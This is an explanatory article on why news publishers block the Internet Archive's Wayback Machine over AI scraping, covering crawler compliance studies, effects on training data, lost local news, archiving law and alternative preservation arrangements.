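Crawlers from the best-known companies mostly follow the rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two recent tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. However, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) describes what appears to be one of the same tests, by Kim and colleagues, as showing only "moderate compliance" among AI bots. It adds that some of the violations came from scrapers using another crawler's name.

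News outlets reported in June 2024 that Perplexity's crawler was disobeying robots.txt. A month later, 26 of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed changed their rules from giving the crawler partial access to giving it none.

These tests don't give a current compliance rate for the whole industry, which would be hard to calculate. Researchers can check whether a crawler that calls itself GPTBot obeys the rule for GPTBot. If a scraper poses as an ordinary browser, they usually can't tell which company runs it or whether it works for an AI company. Named crawlers could therefore have a high compliance rate while a lot of other scraping goes uncounted.

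### Which news sites disallow AI crawlers?

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023.

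They then tested for hard blocks by requesting each homepage under a neutral name and under two names linked to Anthropic. They repeated the neutral request at the end so they could discard sites whose response had changed for some other reason. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites was much smaller than in robots.txt. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, and the other name, Anthropic-AI, by 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites. The robots.txt figures alone therefore make misinformation sites look more open to AI crawlers than they are.

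The test also suggests that a count of robots.txt rules, such as Nieman Lab's, could miss many hard blocks. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both names at the server, only 230 disallowed both in robots.txt.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for effects in the training data itself. They used ratings from the same organization and collected robots.txt files from 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% of which disallowed GPTBot. Among outlets rated high for accuracy, 55.4% disallowed it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political position, the share was 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones.

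The researchers then compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned-up English dataset made from Common Crawl. Text from outlets with high accuracy ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total. The share from strongly partisan sites rose, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. One passage gives a rise from 27.7% to 31.0%, while another reports increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, using different periods.

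The paper doesn't claim that blocking caused these changes, and many other things about the web changed between 2020 and 2025. It also reports no decline in an automated score for the text's educational quality. If blocking played a part, robots.txt rules are keeping some reliable news out of training data, as publishers intend, and leaving partisan sites with a larger share.

### Why a chatbot can still answer from a blocked site

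A newspaper that has just disallowed every crawler may still find its stories in chatbot answers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, using 20 websites about invented people and companies. They gave each visiting crawler its own version of the page, with unique details called canary tokens. Alice might come from New York in one version and Los Angeles in another. If a chatbot later said Alice came from Los Angeles, the researchers could tell which crawler had supplied the page.

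The researchers left the 20 sites open for two months and then questioned 22 chatbots, 18 of which returned identifiable details. They then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers. When they repeated the questions one and two weeks later, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning content from both groups.

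Many of the answers came through search engines. Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that the researchers had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Grok, Perplexity and Qwen used text served to Google's crawler, although none of them belongs to Google. Six chatbots returned text served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. A newspaper that relies on Google for readers cannot easily block Google's crawler.

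The experiment doesn't show that 12 chatbots violated robots.txt. The pages were already in search indexes or the companies' own caches when the rules were added. The chatbots also answered from sites that were offline and so couldn't be crawled. Seiden and colleagues didn't test sites that had disallowed crawlers from the start, and two weeks may be too short for an index to drop a page. They also tested only retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question, not training. Even so, a publisher that blocks a crawler today shouldn't expect existing copies to disappear.

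### What does a model lose without the news?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what developers would give up if they honored every opt-out, including those that sites added after a crawl. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb, and removed the pages of any site that disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which shrank the dataset by 8%. They then trained one model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

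The two models did about equally well. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model with the full data averaged 42.5% and the one without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, using Ben Welsh's list. That model averaged 42.6%. It did no worse on questions about recent changes and political claims, where news ought to help most.

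Fan and colleagues think that reposts and other sources made up for the missing news. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from nytimes.com. Removing sites that had opted out, including nytimes.com itself, lowered that share by only about a quarter, to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from republished articles.

The models trained without opted-out pages did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead them. Medical publishers mattered more than news. When the researchers added opted-out medical pages late in the training of a model that had seen far more text, its score on a biomedical test rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding news instead barely changed its score on questions from Reuters articles (65.1% before, 64.6% after).

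Details from a particular newspaper were also harder to replace. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *Times* articles, the model trained on the full data scored 28.9%, against 27.5% for the one trained without opted-out pages. Both scores are low because small models retain few rare facts. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 36.4% on the same questions. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so they could lose more knowledge when a source disappears.

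The *Times* is also a poor guide to the *Courier*, because dozens of sites may repeat a *Times* scoop, while perhaps only the *Courier* reported how the Millbrook council voted on the fire station. If no one reposted that story, removing the *Courier*'s copies could remove the fact from the training data. General tests like these would barely detect the loss, because they include no questions about Millbrook.

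### Is it worth closing one route?

Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that blocking the Archive "isn't going to stop AI training". He is clearly right about training in general, since five other routes stay open and developers can apparently build a capable model with very little news. But a publisher might still gain something by closing the Archive route.

The Next Web makes the best case for the publishers, arguing that public archives become "the path of least resistance" for AI companies as publishers block direct scraping, sue over it or charge for it. The sites in the January count fit this description. Nearly all had also disallowed Common Crawl, so the Wayback Machine may have been one of the few convenient sources left for their new stories.

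The effect of blocking the Archive depends on how the developer behaves. Suppose the *Courier* disallows AI crawlers in robots.txt but has no hard block. A developer who ignores robots.txt can copy the story from the newspaper's own site without using the Archive. A developer who obeys it might still take the story from a snapshot, since the *Courier*'s rule doesn't apply at the Archive's address. Blocking the Archive stops this second developer. If the *Courier* does have a hard block, blocking the Archive also stops a scraper that can't get past the newspaper's defenses but can open snapshots. We don't know how many developers the block would stop in either case.

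The critics are largely right that a block comes too late for stories that have been online for years. Even an exclusion, which hides a site's old snapshots, doesn't remove the copies in Common Crawl's files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text FineWeb-Edu had gathered before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers can still download all of that text.

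The publishers' argument is stronger for new local reporting. If a newspaper has blocked AI crawlers and Common Crawl, and few other sites repeat its stories, the Archive's snapshot could be the easiest copy for an AI developer to find. Blocking the Archive then has some value, though developers could still get the stories through search indexes or disguised scrapers. A national newspaper gains less because many other sites carry its text.

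The block has a different purpose when a publisher has sold a license. Meta has already paid USA Today Co. for new and archival stories, so blocking the Archive can only make those stories harder to get for companies that haven't paid. The results from Fan and colleagues suggest a limit to that strategy, since a developer who wants a generally capable model may do without the news rather than buy it.

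### Would blocking cost publishers readers?

Masnick also warns that publishers "may be making themselves invisible" as more people search with AI, because sites missing from training data are increasingly missing from results. The article gives no figures for this, and Masnick doesn't distinguish between training and search. The *Courier*'s robots.txt, for instance, blocks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but allows OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler.

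The canary experiment is evidence against the link Masnick draws. Its websites were new and their subjects invented, so the chatbots almost certainly hadn't learned about them in training. Yet 18 chatbots found them through search, and none of the crawlers that supplied the answers belonged to the Archive. Blocking the Archive should therefore do little or nothing to reduce a newspaper's visibility in AI search.

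Refusing the AI companies' own search crawlers is riskier, but the number of readers at stake has been small. According to Cloudflare figures cited by PPC Land, OpenAI's crawlers fetched 1,091 pages for every visitor they sent to a site in July 2025, and Anthropic's fetched 38,000. At OpenAI's rate, the 70 million requests that USA Today Co. refused in September 2025 would correspond to about 64,000 visits, a tiny fraction of its monthly page views. This estimate is rough because the rate is an average across many sites. But AI platforms were sending 357% more visitors in June 2025 than a year earlier, so a publisher that refuses their search crawlers could lose more readers in future.

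## What is lost when local news is not archived?

Few newspapers keep every story online exactly as it first appeared, mostly for mundane reasons. If they did, later readers would lose very little when a newspaper blocked the Archive.

### How online news disappears

News stories disappear most abruptly when a site closes. When the news site The Messenger ran out of money in early 2024, the web addresses of all its stories began redirecting to a single static page, according to Nieman Reports' *Saving the First Draft of History*. Soon afterwards, the owner of DCist, a local news site in Washington, D.C., closed it and made its past stories unreachable in the same way. Staff, readers and several elected officials protested, and the owner agreed to keep the old site online for at least a year.

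A buyer can also take over a defunct site's address. The Hairpin, a site led by women writers, closed and came back years later as a clickbait site full of AI-written articles. An old link to one of its essays may now lead to an article about celebrities' teeth.

Stories also disappear from newspapers that are still publishing. Most newsrooms rely on their content management system, the software that puts stories on the web, to keep old work online. A 2021 study by the Reynolds Journalism Institute at the University of Missouri found that no newsroom was deliberately deleting its work, but only seven were actively preserving all of it. Changing software or upgrading a server can break links and erase years of stories. Readers may not notice, because the old address often redirects to the new site. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) describes the same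 happening to a school in Tehran, whose old web address still works although its earlier pages are gone.

Karl Bode, who has reported on telecom policy for decades, writes in Techdirt that website owners have deleted the vast majority of his articles.

Edits are harder to spot because the story's link still works. Newsrooms overwrite live blogs as events unfold and revise ordinary stories too. News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news stories, logged a new version of The Guardian's *How Trump has supercharged the immigration crackdown* (2025) about four hours after the first. Many edits are improvements, such as the *Courier*'s correction of the vote from 4–3 to 5–2, but a resident who wants to know what the town read on Tuesday night needs the first version.

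### How much has gone, and how much did the Archive save?

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) is the usual source for how many web pages disappear. It took a random sample of just under 1 million pages that Common Crawl had copied between 2013 and 2023, about 90,000 for each year, and found that a quarter no longer existed in October 2023. Of the full sample, 16% had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% had disappeared along with the whole site. Losses were higher among older pages, reaching 38% for those from 2013.

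The 38% figure comes from a sample of web pages of every kind, so it is not the share of news stories that vanished. Pew studied news sites separately and found that 5% of the links from their pages to other websites were dead, but it didn't measure how many news stories had disappeared.

Pew's method was also cautious, since it counted a page as gone only if trying to open it produced one of nine definitive error codes. Pew could therefore have counted a story as accessible if its address redirected to a working page, as The Messenger's addresses did, or if an editor had completely rewritten it.

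David Rosenthal, a digital preservation specialist, objected on DSHR's Blog (2024) that Pew had ignored web archives, which hold copies of some pages that are no longer online. Sawood Alam, the Wayback Machine's research lead, later obtained Pew's list of 5.4 million web addresses, including its news, government and Wikipedia samples, and looked them up in the Wayback Machine.

The body of Alam's post for the Internet Archive, *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), explains that the pages rescued by the Wayback Machine make up roughly 15% of all the sampled pages from 2013, dead or alive. People often misquote this result, partly because the summary at the top of the post says the Wayback Machine has rescued "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages". The Internet Archive repeats this claim in its FAQ on the blocks, and so does Fight for the Future in *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times,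 and USA Today*.

Of every 100 pages from 2013, 38 were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of 14 or 15 of those, or about 38%. The conference slides *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) had already given that figure. The match with Pew's 38%, the share of all 2013 pages that were dead, is a coincidence. The Archive's FAQ therefore understates its record by more than half, but about 62% of the dead pages still had no snapshot.

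| Sample | Dead | Dead, but in the Wayback Machine | Dead, with no snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages from 2013 | 38% | about 15% | about 23% |
| General web pages, 2013–2023 | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| All 5.4 million addresses | 26% | 16% | 10% |

The second and third rows overstate how much the Archive captures on its own. Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl, and the Archive has added recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine, so nearly all the dead pages from the last three years are in the Wayback Machine. The 2013 row is a better guide. Common Crawl is unlikely to fill the gaps for newspapers that block the Archive, since nearly all the sites in Nieman Lab's January count also disallowed Common Crawl's crawler.

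A further 18% of the 5.4 million addresses still worked but had no snapshot, so the Wayback Machine would have no copy of those pages if their sites closed. The reasons Alam lists include paywalls, bot blocking and the Archive's limited resources.

Alam's post doesn't report a separate result for news, although Pew's data would allow one, so we don't know how likely the Archive was to save a local news story before the blocks. If the 2013 figures are representative, the Archive would have missed many stories anyway, but an effective block still removes a reasonable chance that a story is saved.

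### Why local papers matter most

A local news story may be the only record of an event, as with the *Courier*'s report of the council vote. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, gives a similar example in Nieman Reports. A city council issues bonds for a water treatment plant and makes promises about it, and five years later residents want to check what was promised.

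Many places have already lost the newspaper that would have covered such a vote. Almost 40% of local US newspapers have vanished since 2005, according to Medill's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Northwestern University's journalism school. Poynter (2025) reports that this amounts to nearly 3,500 papers, including 136 in the latest year, and that 50 million people have limited or no access to reliable local news. The number of "news deserts" rose from 206 to 213 in a year, according to Audacy's *News deserts widen as newspapers continue to close*.

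B.J. Mendelson edits *The Monroe Gazette*, a newsletter that covers one such area in New York State, including Rockland and Sullivan counties. In a petition quoted by Deck and Tameez, Mendelson reports relying heavily on old articles from "now deceased, or zombie-fied, media outlets" and says the work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Archive. Steve Rhodes, a former online editor of the now-closed *San Francisco Bay Guardian*, told Fight for the Future that the newspaper's print issues are being digitized, but that many online-only stories and columns now exist only in the Wayback Machine.

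The current blocks haven't harmed Mendelson or Rhodes, because the Archive saved those pages years ago. The danger is to papers that close in the future, but most of those closing now don't belong to the chains that dominate Nieman Lab's list. According to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025), half of the 136 papers that closed recently belonged to owners with five or fewer papers, and investment firms owned only eight of them. The Archive can presumably still save many of the small independents.

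Chain papers face a different risk because one company controls so many of them. If USA Today Co. moved its papers to new publishing software and the transfer went badly, about 210 communities could lose old stories at once. The Archive's copies would be most useful in a case like this.

Blocking also makes it harder to archive a site just before it shuts down. In February 2024, a reporter told the Wayback Machine's Mark Graham of rumors that VICE News might go offline. Graham's team began extra crawls of the site, adding to the thousands of snapshots it already had. If a site has a hard block, the publisher must first let the crawler in, and a company that is laying off its staff may not do so.

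### Which uses need archived news?

The Wayback Machine's defenders often cite investigations that relied on snapshots of government pages. A newspaper's block doesn't affect those pages, so the examples show the value of the Wayback Machine but not the damage the blocks do.

The best-known example is an April 2026 *USA Today* report on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Knibbs, its reporters used the Wayback Machine to compile detention statistics and track changes at the agency, while their employer barred the Archive from saving the company's own journalism. Graham called this "a little ironic". Lark-Marie Anton, a company spokesperson, said the policy was "not about specifically blocking the Internet Archive" but part of a wider effort against scraping bots.

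The report was probably the one by Ignacio Calderon that Bangor Daily News (2026) republished. It found that ICE had taken an average of 27 days to update its detention data so far that year, although Congress requires an update every two weeks. The article doesn't explain how Calderon worked out the delay or mention the Wayback Machine. But regular snapshots of ICE's statistics page would show roughly when each update appeared, and would preserve any figures the agency later replaced.

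USA Today Co.'s robots.txt rules apply to its own sites, not ICE's, so its reporters could repeat the analysis. The criticism of the company is fair, since it benefits from an archive it won't contribute to. Its policy puts the record of Calderon's article at risk, though in this case the Bangor paper has a copy.

The Archive can't preserve data that an agency doesn't publish. As of mid-July, ICE had released no detention report since April 9, according to The Marshall Project (2026), and at least three lawsuits were seeking the missing data.

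Freelance journalist Brishti Basu reported on misleading statements in a Vancouver Police Department press release. The department then changed the release and accused Basu on Twitter of falsifying information, but a snapshot of the original page proved that the police had altered it. Glenn Kessler, formerly *The Washington Post*'s fact checker, used saved reports and data from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, after the Trump administration took down its website.

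Some media criticism depends on archived news. In *The Internet Archive faces a new threat*, Kennedy describes using the Archive to follow how *The New York Times* changed its coverage of an explosion at a Gaza City hospital in October 2023. The *Times* and other outlets first reported, without verification, that Israeli forces had bombed the hospital, and later had to walk back the claim. The *Times* now hard-blocks the Archive's crawlers, so a critic trying to trace its changes to a story today would probably find no snapshots to compare.

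Wikipedia relies on archived news on a much larger scale. It links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved at the Archive, in 249 languages, according to Archive staff cited in *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), an article by Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that Techdirt reprinted. Wikipedia's editors cite sources so readers can check claims, and a snapshot lets them do so after the original page is gone. Pew Research Center found that 11% of the reference links in a sample of English-language Wikipedia articles were dead, counting links to all kinds of sites, not just news.

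Most of the 2.6 million links should keep working unless newspapers also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages. Wikipedia's editors may have no snapshot to link to for new stories from a paper that blocks the Archive.

Mullin and the Archive both say that lawyers and courts also use the Wayback Machine, but neither describes a case or estimates how many cases involve news. Newspapers' blocks could matter in a libel suit, where the useful snapshot might be the article as it read before the newspaper corrected it. They wouldn't affect a contract dispute that depends on a snapshot of a company's old terms of service.

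The Internet Archive counts more than 100 news articles a month that cite or rely on its snapshots. It doesn't say how many of those articles used archived news, so we can't tell from this figure how much journalism the blocks would hinder.

### What could readers use instead?

The Wayback Machine isn't the only record of these publishers' work. Some alternatives are better for finding an old story, but few record edits made after publication.

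| Record | Who can use it | Cost to the reader | Does it show changes after publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's own website | Anyone, or subscribers if it has a paywall | Free or a subscription | Usually only the latest version, perhaps with a correction note |
| Publisher's scans of its print editions | Often subscribers only | Usually a subscription | No, except for corrections printed in later issues |
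| ProQuest and similar databases | Mainly members of subscribing libraries and universities | Usually free to members; the library pays | Generally one version of each story |
| Print copies and microfilm | Anyone who can visit a library that holds them | Usually free | No, except for corrections printed in later issues |
| News Sniffer | Anyone online | Free | Yes, for the stories it follows |
| Wayback Machine | Anyone online | Free | Yes, if it has snapshots from before and after the change |

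*The Atlantic*, which blocks the Archive, has an unusually good archive of its own. In 2022 it put every issue since 1857 online for subscribers, and each older article links to a PDF of the printed page, including the advertisements. Its digital stories are all online too, but not always in their original form. When the magazine retired the software behind its Notes blogs in 2021, it kept the text but lost the layout, and each post now carries a message explaining the change.

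Few local newspapers could afford this. Not many outlets can pay for an archivist, or even a full-time web developer to keep links working, according to Nieman Reports. Large publishers have gaps too. Graham recalls a senior researcher at *The New York Times* saying that its staff had used material from the Wayback Machine "that we can't even find in our own archives". Graham has an interest in telling that story. But the *Times* is among the publishers best able to keep a full record, so smaller papers probably have more gaps.

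ProQuest sells newspaper databases to libraries. These are often better than the Wayback Machine for finding, for example, what a newspaper reported about a fire station over ten years, because readers can search the text of the stories. But they cover only the papers and years that the company has arranged to include, and readers need access through a library that subscribes. Text-only versions also leave out the photographs and the rest of the page.

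Print and microfilm are dependable because each edition is self-contained and nobody can revise it. In much of the United States, residents can go to the local library and read what the newspaper reported a century ago. But they may have to piece together their town's experience of the Covid-19 pandemic from several sources, since some of that reporting appeared only online and many newsrooms' case-tracking dashboards have vanished. Some European countries address this by requiring publishers to save their sites, including paywalled ones, for the national library.

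A library may also rely on the Archive to make its collection available. After *The Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, closed in 2013, Northeastern University acquired the rights to the paper's work and arranged for the Internet Archive to host its print and online archives. Kennedy, a former *Phoenix* columnist, helped arrange the donation.

The surviving record of the *Courier*'s fire station story depends largely on whether the story appeared in print. If Wednesday's edition went to press before the editor learned of the mistake, the library's copy will show the 4–3 vote, and Thursday's may carry the correction. If the story ran only online and the Archive's crawler couldn't access the site, the first version may survive only in the newspaper's publishing system, if the software kept it.

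## How could news be preserved without supplying AI companies?

The campaign against the blocks began in April 2026, when more than 100 journalists, including the television host Rachel Maddow and the writer Cory Doctorow, wrote to thank the Internet Archive and praise the Wayback Machine. Fight for the Future's *100+ Journalists Applaud the Internet Archive’s Role In Preserving the Public Record* (2026) quotes their view that the Archive "does not engage in paywall circumvention or irresponsible scraping". By June, 275 journalists had signed the letter.

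The letter was addressed to the Archive, so it contained no requests to publishers. On May 3, World Press Freedom Day, the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) launched a petition calling on the leaders of news outlets, naming *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and *USA Today*, to commit publicly to working with the Archive. The group says more than 20,000 people have signed.

The petition's best argument appeals to the publishers' own interests. If a mayor wanted the *Courier* to delete its fire station story, a snapshot outside the newspaper's control would make the deletion less useful, so the mayor might not press for it. The petition calls the publishers' concerns about AI "wholly hypothetical", which is too strong for the same reasons that the Archive's description of them as "unfounded" is.

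The closest thing to a reply was a video by Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, which appeared a week after the journalists' letter and before the petition. The organizers complain that he "didn't commit to finding a solution". Mark Graham told Deck and Tameez in May that the Archive was "in conversation with many publishers", but the Internet Archive's *FAQ*, updated in late June, names no publisher that had changed its position. Between June and early December, no publisher appears to have announced lifting, tightening or renegotiating a block, although talks may be going on in private.

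The EFF wants the courts to settle the disputes over AI training while the Archive keeps saving pages. It doesn't urge publishers to sue, and it thinks AI companies have a strong fair use case. A publisher that followed this advice would stop blocking the Archive and, if the EFF is right about the law, would also lose in court.

Kendra Albert, a media lawyer, helped found Perma.cc, which preserves pages cited in scholarship and court filings. On the Internet Archive's podcast, Albert guesses that publishers keep blocking the Archive partly because their lawyers find it simpler to refuse every bot than to explain why some may copy everything and others nothing. Albert thinks employees have a better chance than outsiders of changing such a policy.

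A reader who commented on the Internet Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026) made a more basic objection, asking why one organization should be free to hold and show newspaper archives that public libraries usually pay for. The reader said that changing that would take "more than a simple petition".

### Is web archiving legal?

Under US law, an archive has to justify both copying a story and fetching it from the newspaper's server.

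Archives rely on fair use to justify their copying. Albert points to rulings, mostly from the early 2000s, that allowed Google to keep cached copies of entire web pages and to use images in search results. The EFF also cites rulings that allowed Google to scan whole books for a searchable database. Albert thinks archives have strong arguments on purpose and market harm, especially when people use snapshots for criticism or to hold institutions to account. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on web archives.

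The comparison with Google's book search is also imperfect, because Google showed searchers only short extracts from books under copyright, while the Wayback Machine shows the whole story. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the Archive in *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, holding that its free lending of scanned books was not fair use, partly because the scans could replace the publishers' ebooks. The case didn't concern the Wayback Machine, but a newspaper could make a similar argument about a snapshot of a story it sells to subscribers. The argument would be much weaker for a story the newspaper no longer offers anywhere. The Archive therefore seems to have a stronger legal case for storing a current story than for showing it to everyone for free.

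Section 108 of the Copyright Act gives libraries some extra rights, but Congress wrote it with physical collections in mind. A library may make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if it can't buy a replacement at a fair price. It may not offer a digital copy outside its own building. The section helps a library whose printed copies of the *Courier* are crumbling, but not one that wants to copy a website it never owned. Graham points to the Vanderbilt clause, an exception Congress made for archives of television news, but news websites have no equivalent.

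The law on fetching pages is less settled, and motive matters less. Website owners have sued scrapers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and under section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical protections. Some have also claimed trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's property, which usually requires harm to the website's equipment. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the anti-hacking law.

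A Disallow line on its own seems to have little legal force under section 1201. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the newspapers' suits against OpenAI, dismissed a claim by the digital publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated that section by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass but doesn't control who can walk on it. Other courts don't have to agree, and a publisher could still cite its robots.txt file in another kind of claim, so Albert treats the wider question as open. But on Stein's reasoning, the Archive would risk less by ignoring a Disallow line than by disguising its crawler to get past a hard block.

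Albert warns that rulings against commercial scrapers could also hurt archives and academic researchers, who use much the same tools. In fair use cases, judges can consider why a copy was made, but they have less room to do so under the anti-hacking law. Albert says archives have mostly avoided lawsuits by responding when site owners complain. The Archive therefore has good reason to grant exclusions even when it might win in court.

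In some countries, libraries don't need permission to copy news because legal deposit laws require publishers to supply national libraries with their work. The United Kingdom extended its rules to websites in 2013, so the British Library and five other libraries may copy British sites, including paywalled pages, without the owners' consent. Readers can generally see the copies only on the libraries' premises, and each library may show a given item to only one reader at a time. A publisher can request an embargo of up to three years if earlier access would unreasonably harm its interests. The United States has no comparable system for news websites, so American publishers and archives would have to agree on such terms themselves.

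| Arrangement | What publishers get | What readers get | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save now, open later | Time to sell recent stories without a free copy online | Older stories, and perhaps those of papers that close | The archive |
| Reading rooms only | Copies that outsiders can't reach over the internet | The full collection, if they can visit | Libraries, often with public money |
| No bulk access, pages viewable | An obstacle to mass copying | Single pages, though some are harder to find | The archive |
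| Deposit by the publisher | A choice of what to hand over and on what terms | Whatever the agreement allows | The publisher, a library or a grant |
| Machine-readable rules | A stated refusal of AI training, or a price for it | Ordinary snapshots | Mostly AI developers, if they agree to buy licenses |

### Embargoes and reading rooms

Under an embargo, the Archive would save the *Courier*'s story on March 3, 2026, but keep the snapshot closed until, say, March 2029. The agreement could allow the Archive to open it sooner if the newspaper's site shut down. Until then, the *Courier* could sell subscriptions and AI licenses without competing against a free copy in the Wayback Machine.

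An embargo would suit a publisher that expects current news to be worth more than old stories, as USA Today Co. does. It would be less useful to a publisher that also wants to sell its back catalog, because those stories would gradually become free to read. Readers would also have to wait to see what a newspaper had changed. Albert describes a bot on the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon that compares *The New York Times*'s headlines when they first appear with the versions 20 minutes later. The bot seems to use the newspaper's own headline feed, so an embargo wouldn't stop it. But a critic who wanted to compare two versions of an article that week couldn't open either snapshot.

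No newspaper appears to have announced an embargo agreement with the Archive. *The Guardian*'s filtering could work like an embargo if the Archive is storing the hidden articles and may release them later.

Reading rooms protect publishers better because a scraper that spreads its requests over 10,000 household internet connections still can't open a snapshot available only on a library computer. But a Millbrook resident would struggle to read the snapshots if the nearest such computer were in San Francisco. It would be better to put one in every public library, which would give residents roughly the access they had when newspapers were on paper. Graham recalls reading the *Times* that way as a child.

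Even then, most people would lose the convenience of the Wayback Machine. A Wikipedia reader who clicked on an archived news story at home would get a notice to visit a library. Somebody would also have to pay for secure computers in thousands of libraries. I think reading rooms make most sense as a fallback for publishers that would otherwise allow no copies, because stories preserved this way in 2026 could still be made easy to reach in 2046.

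### Limits on bulk access

*The Guardian*'s removal from the API is already an example of the third arrangement, which inconveniences ordinary readers the least. But it depends on the Archive detecting disguised scrapers, and a publisher may doubt that it can. The Archive has also switched off its list of saved addresses for *The New York Times*, but the *Times* still blocks the crawlers.

Researchers who study thousands of articles at once also lose access, and publishers may not mind, because some sell that access. Dave Hansen, who directs the Authors Alliance, recalls working a few years ago with a library that was negotiating for a large newspaper's data at a six-figure price. The Archive could give vetted researchers bulk access under a contract that forbids AI training, but publishers that charge for the same data would have little reason to approve.

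### Deposits and newsroom training

*Salon*, one of the first magazines to publish only online, announced in 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. The Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* offers more than 250,000 of its articles, along with an experimental tool, the Salon Explorer, for browsing the work of over 20,000 writers. The articles are copies that the Wayback Machine collected over nearly three decades, not a deposit from *Salon*. If *Salon* had blocked the crawler for its last few years, the collection would presumably lack articles from that period.

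The Explorer helps readers find a story when they have lost its address. It also organizes the snapshots into something closer to the "structured databases" that *The Guardian*'s Robert Hahn thinks AI businesses want. A magazine that is closing may not mind, but a newspaper still selling licenses could reasonably object to having its snapshots organized this way.

A publisher can deposit its files directly with a library and agree with it on who may see them. The library can then keep material that crawlers often miss, such as databases and paywalled stories. Library Futures' *Libraries Can Preserve Local Digital News* notes that some academic libraries already store newsrooms' photo collections. It suggests that they also archive stories that nonprofit newsrooms publish under Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. Such a license largely solves the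 library's copyright problem, but AI developers may be able to rely on it too.

A deposit is also less independent of the publisher than a crawl. The *Courier* might hand over only the corrected story with the 5–2 vote, leaving no sign that it first reported 4–3. Graham's advice is "to never trust a publisher to do the job of a library".

The Archive's largest project with newsrooms is Today's News for Tomorrow, which gives them training and free web archiving. The Archive and two journalism organizations, the Poynter Institute and Investigative Reporters and Editors, received $1 million for it from Press Forward, a fund for local news (Internet Archive, 2025). They plan to train 300 newsrooms in six groups over two years. Graham has spoken of the 300 as if they were already taking part, but the Archive's later posts describe the figure as a target.

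The grant comes to at most about $3,300 per newsroom, before the cost of running the program. That may be enough to teach an editor how to set up regular captures, but someone will have to pay for storage long after the two years end.

The first group had 34 digital publications, most of them small, according to a list published by the Internet Archive. They include *Athens County Independent* in Ohio and *Lake County News* in California. These newsrooms applied to join, so they are not the ones that most need persuading. The *Chicago Tribune* has also received the training, although its parent company's sites are among those that disallow the Archive. If the *Tribune* uses Archive-It, it can set the crawler to ignore robots.txt and save its own stories without changing the rule for anyone else. A chain could do the same for all its papers and choose which collections to open to the public.

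In June 2026 the three partners held a meeting of journalists and librarians on local news preservation in Maryland. Several groups there recommended starting at once instead of waiting for perfect standards. More than one proposed fellowships that would place archivists in newsrooms. Participants also argued that a free, searchable archive tends to benefit the newsroom that made it. The Archive's account includes no figures to support this, and the Archive has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A newspaper could easily test the claim by opening part of its archive and counting the extra visits and subscriptions.

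### Rules that separate archiving from AI training

A robots.txt file can already treat the Archive differently from AI developers. Suppose the *Courier* replaced its current rules with these:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first pair of lines lets the Archive's crawler visit the whole site. In the second pair, the *Courier* uses the entry that OpenAI announced in October 2026 to ask companies not to train on its pages, whichever crawler collected them. The Archive could save the fire station story, and OpenAI could still show it in search results but would not train on it.

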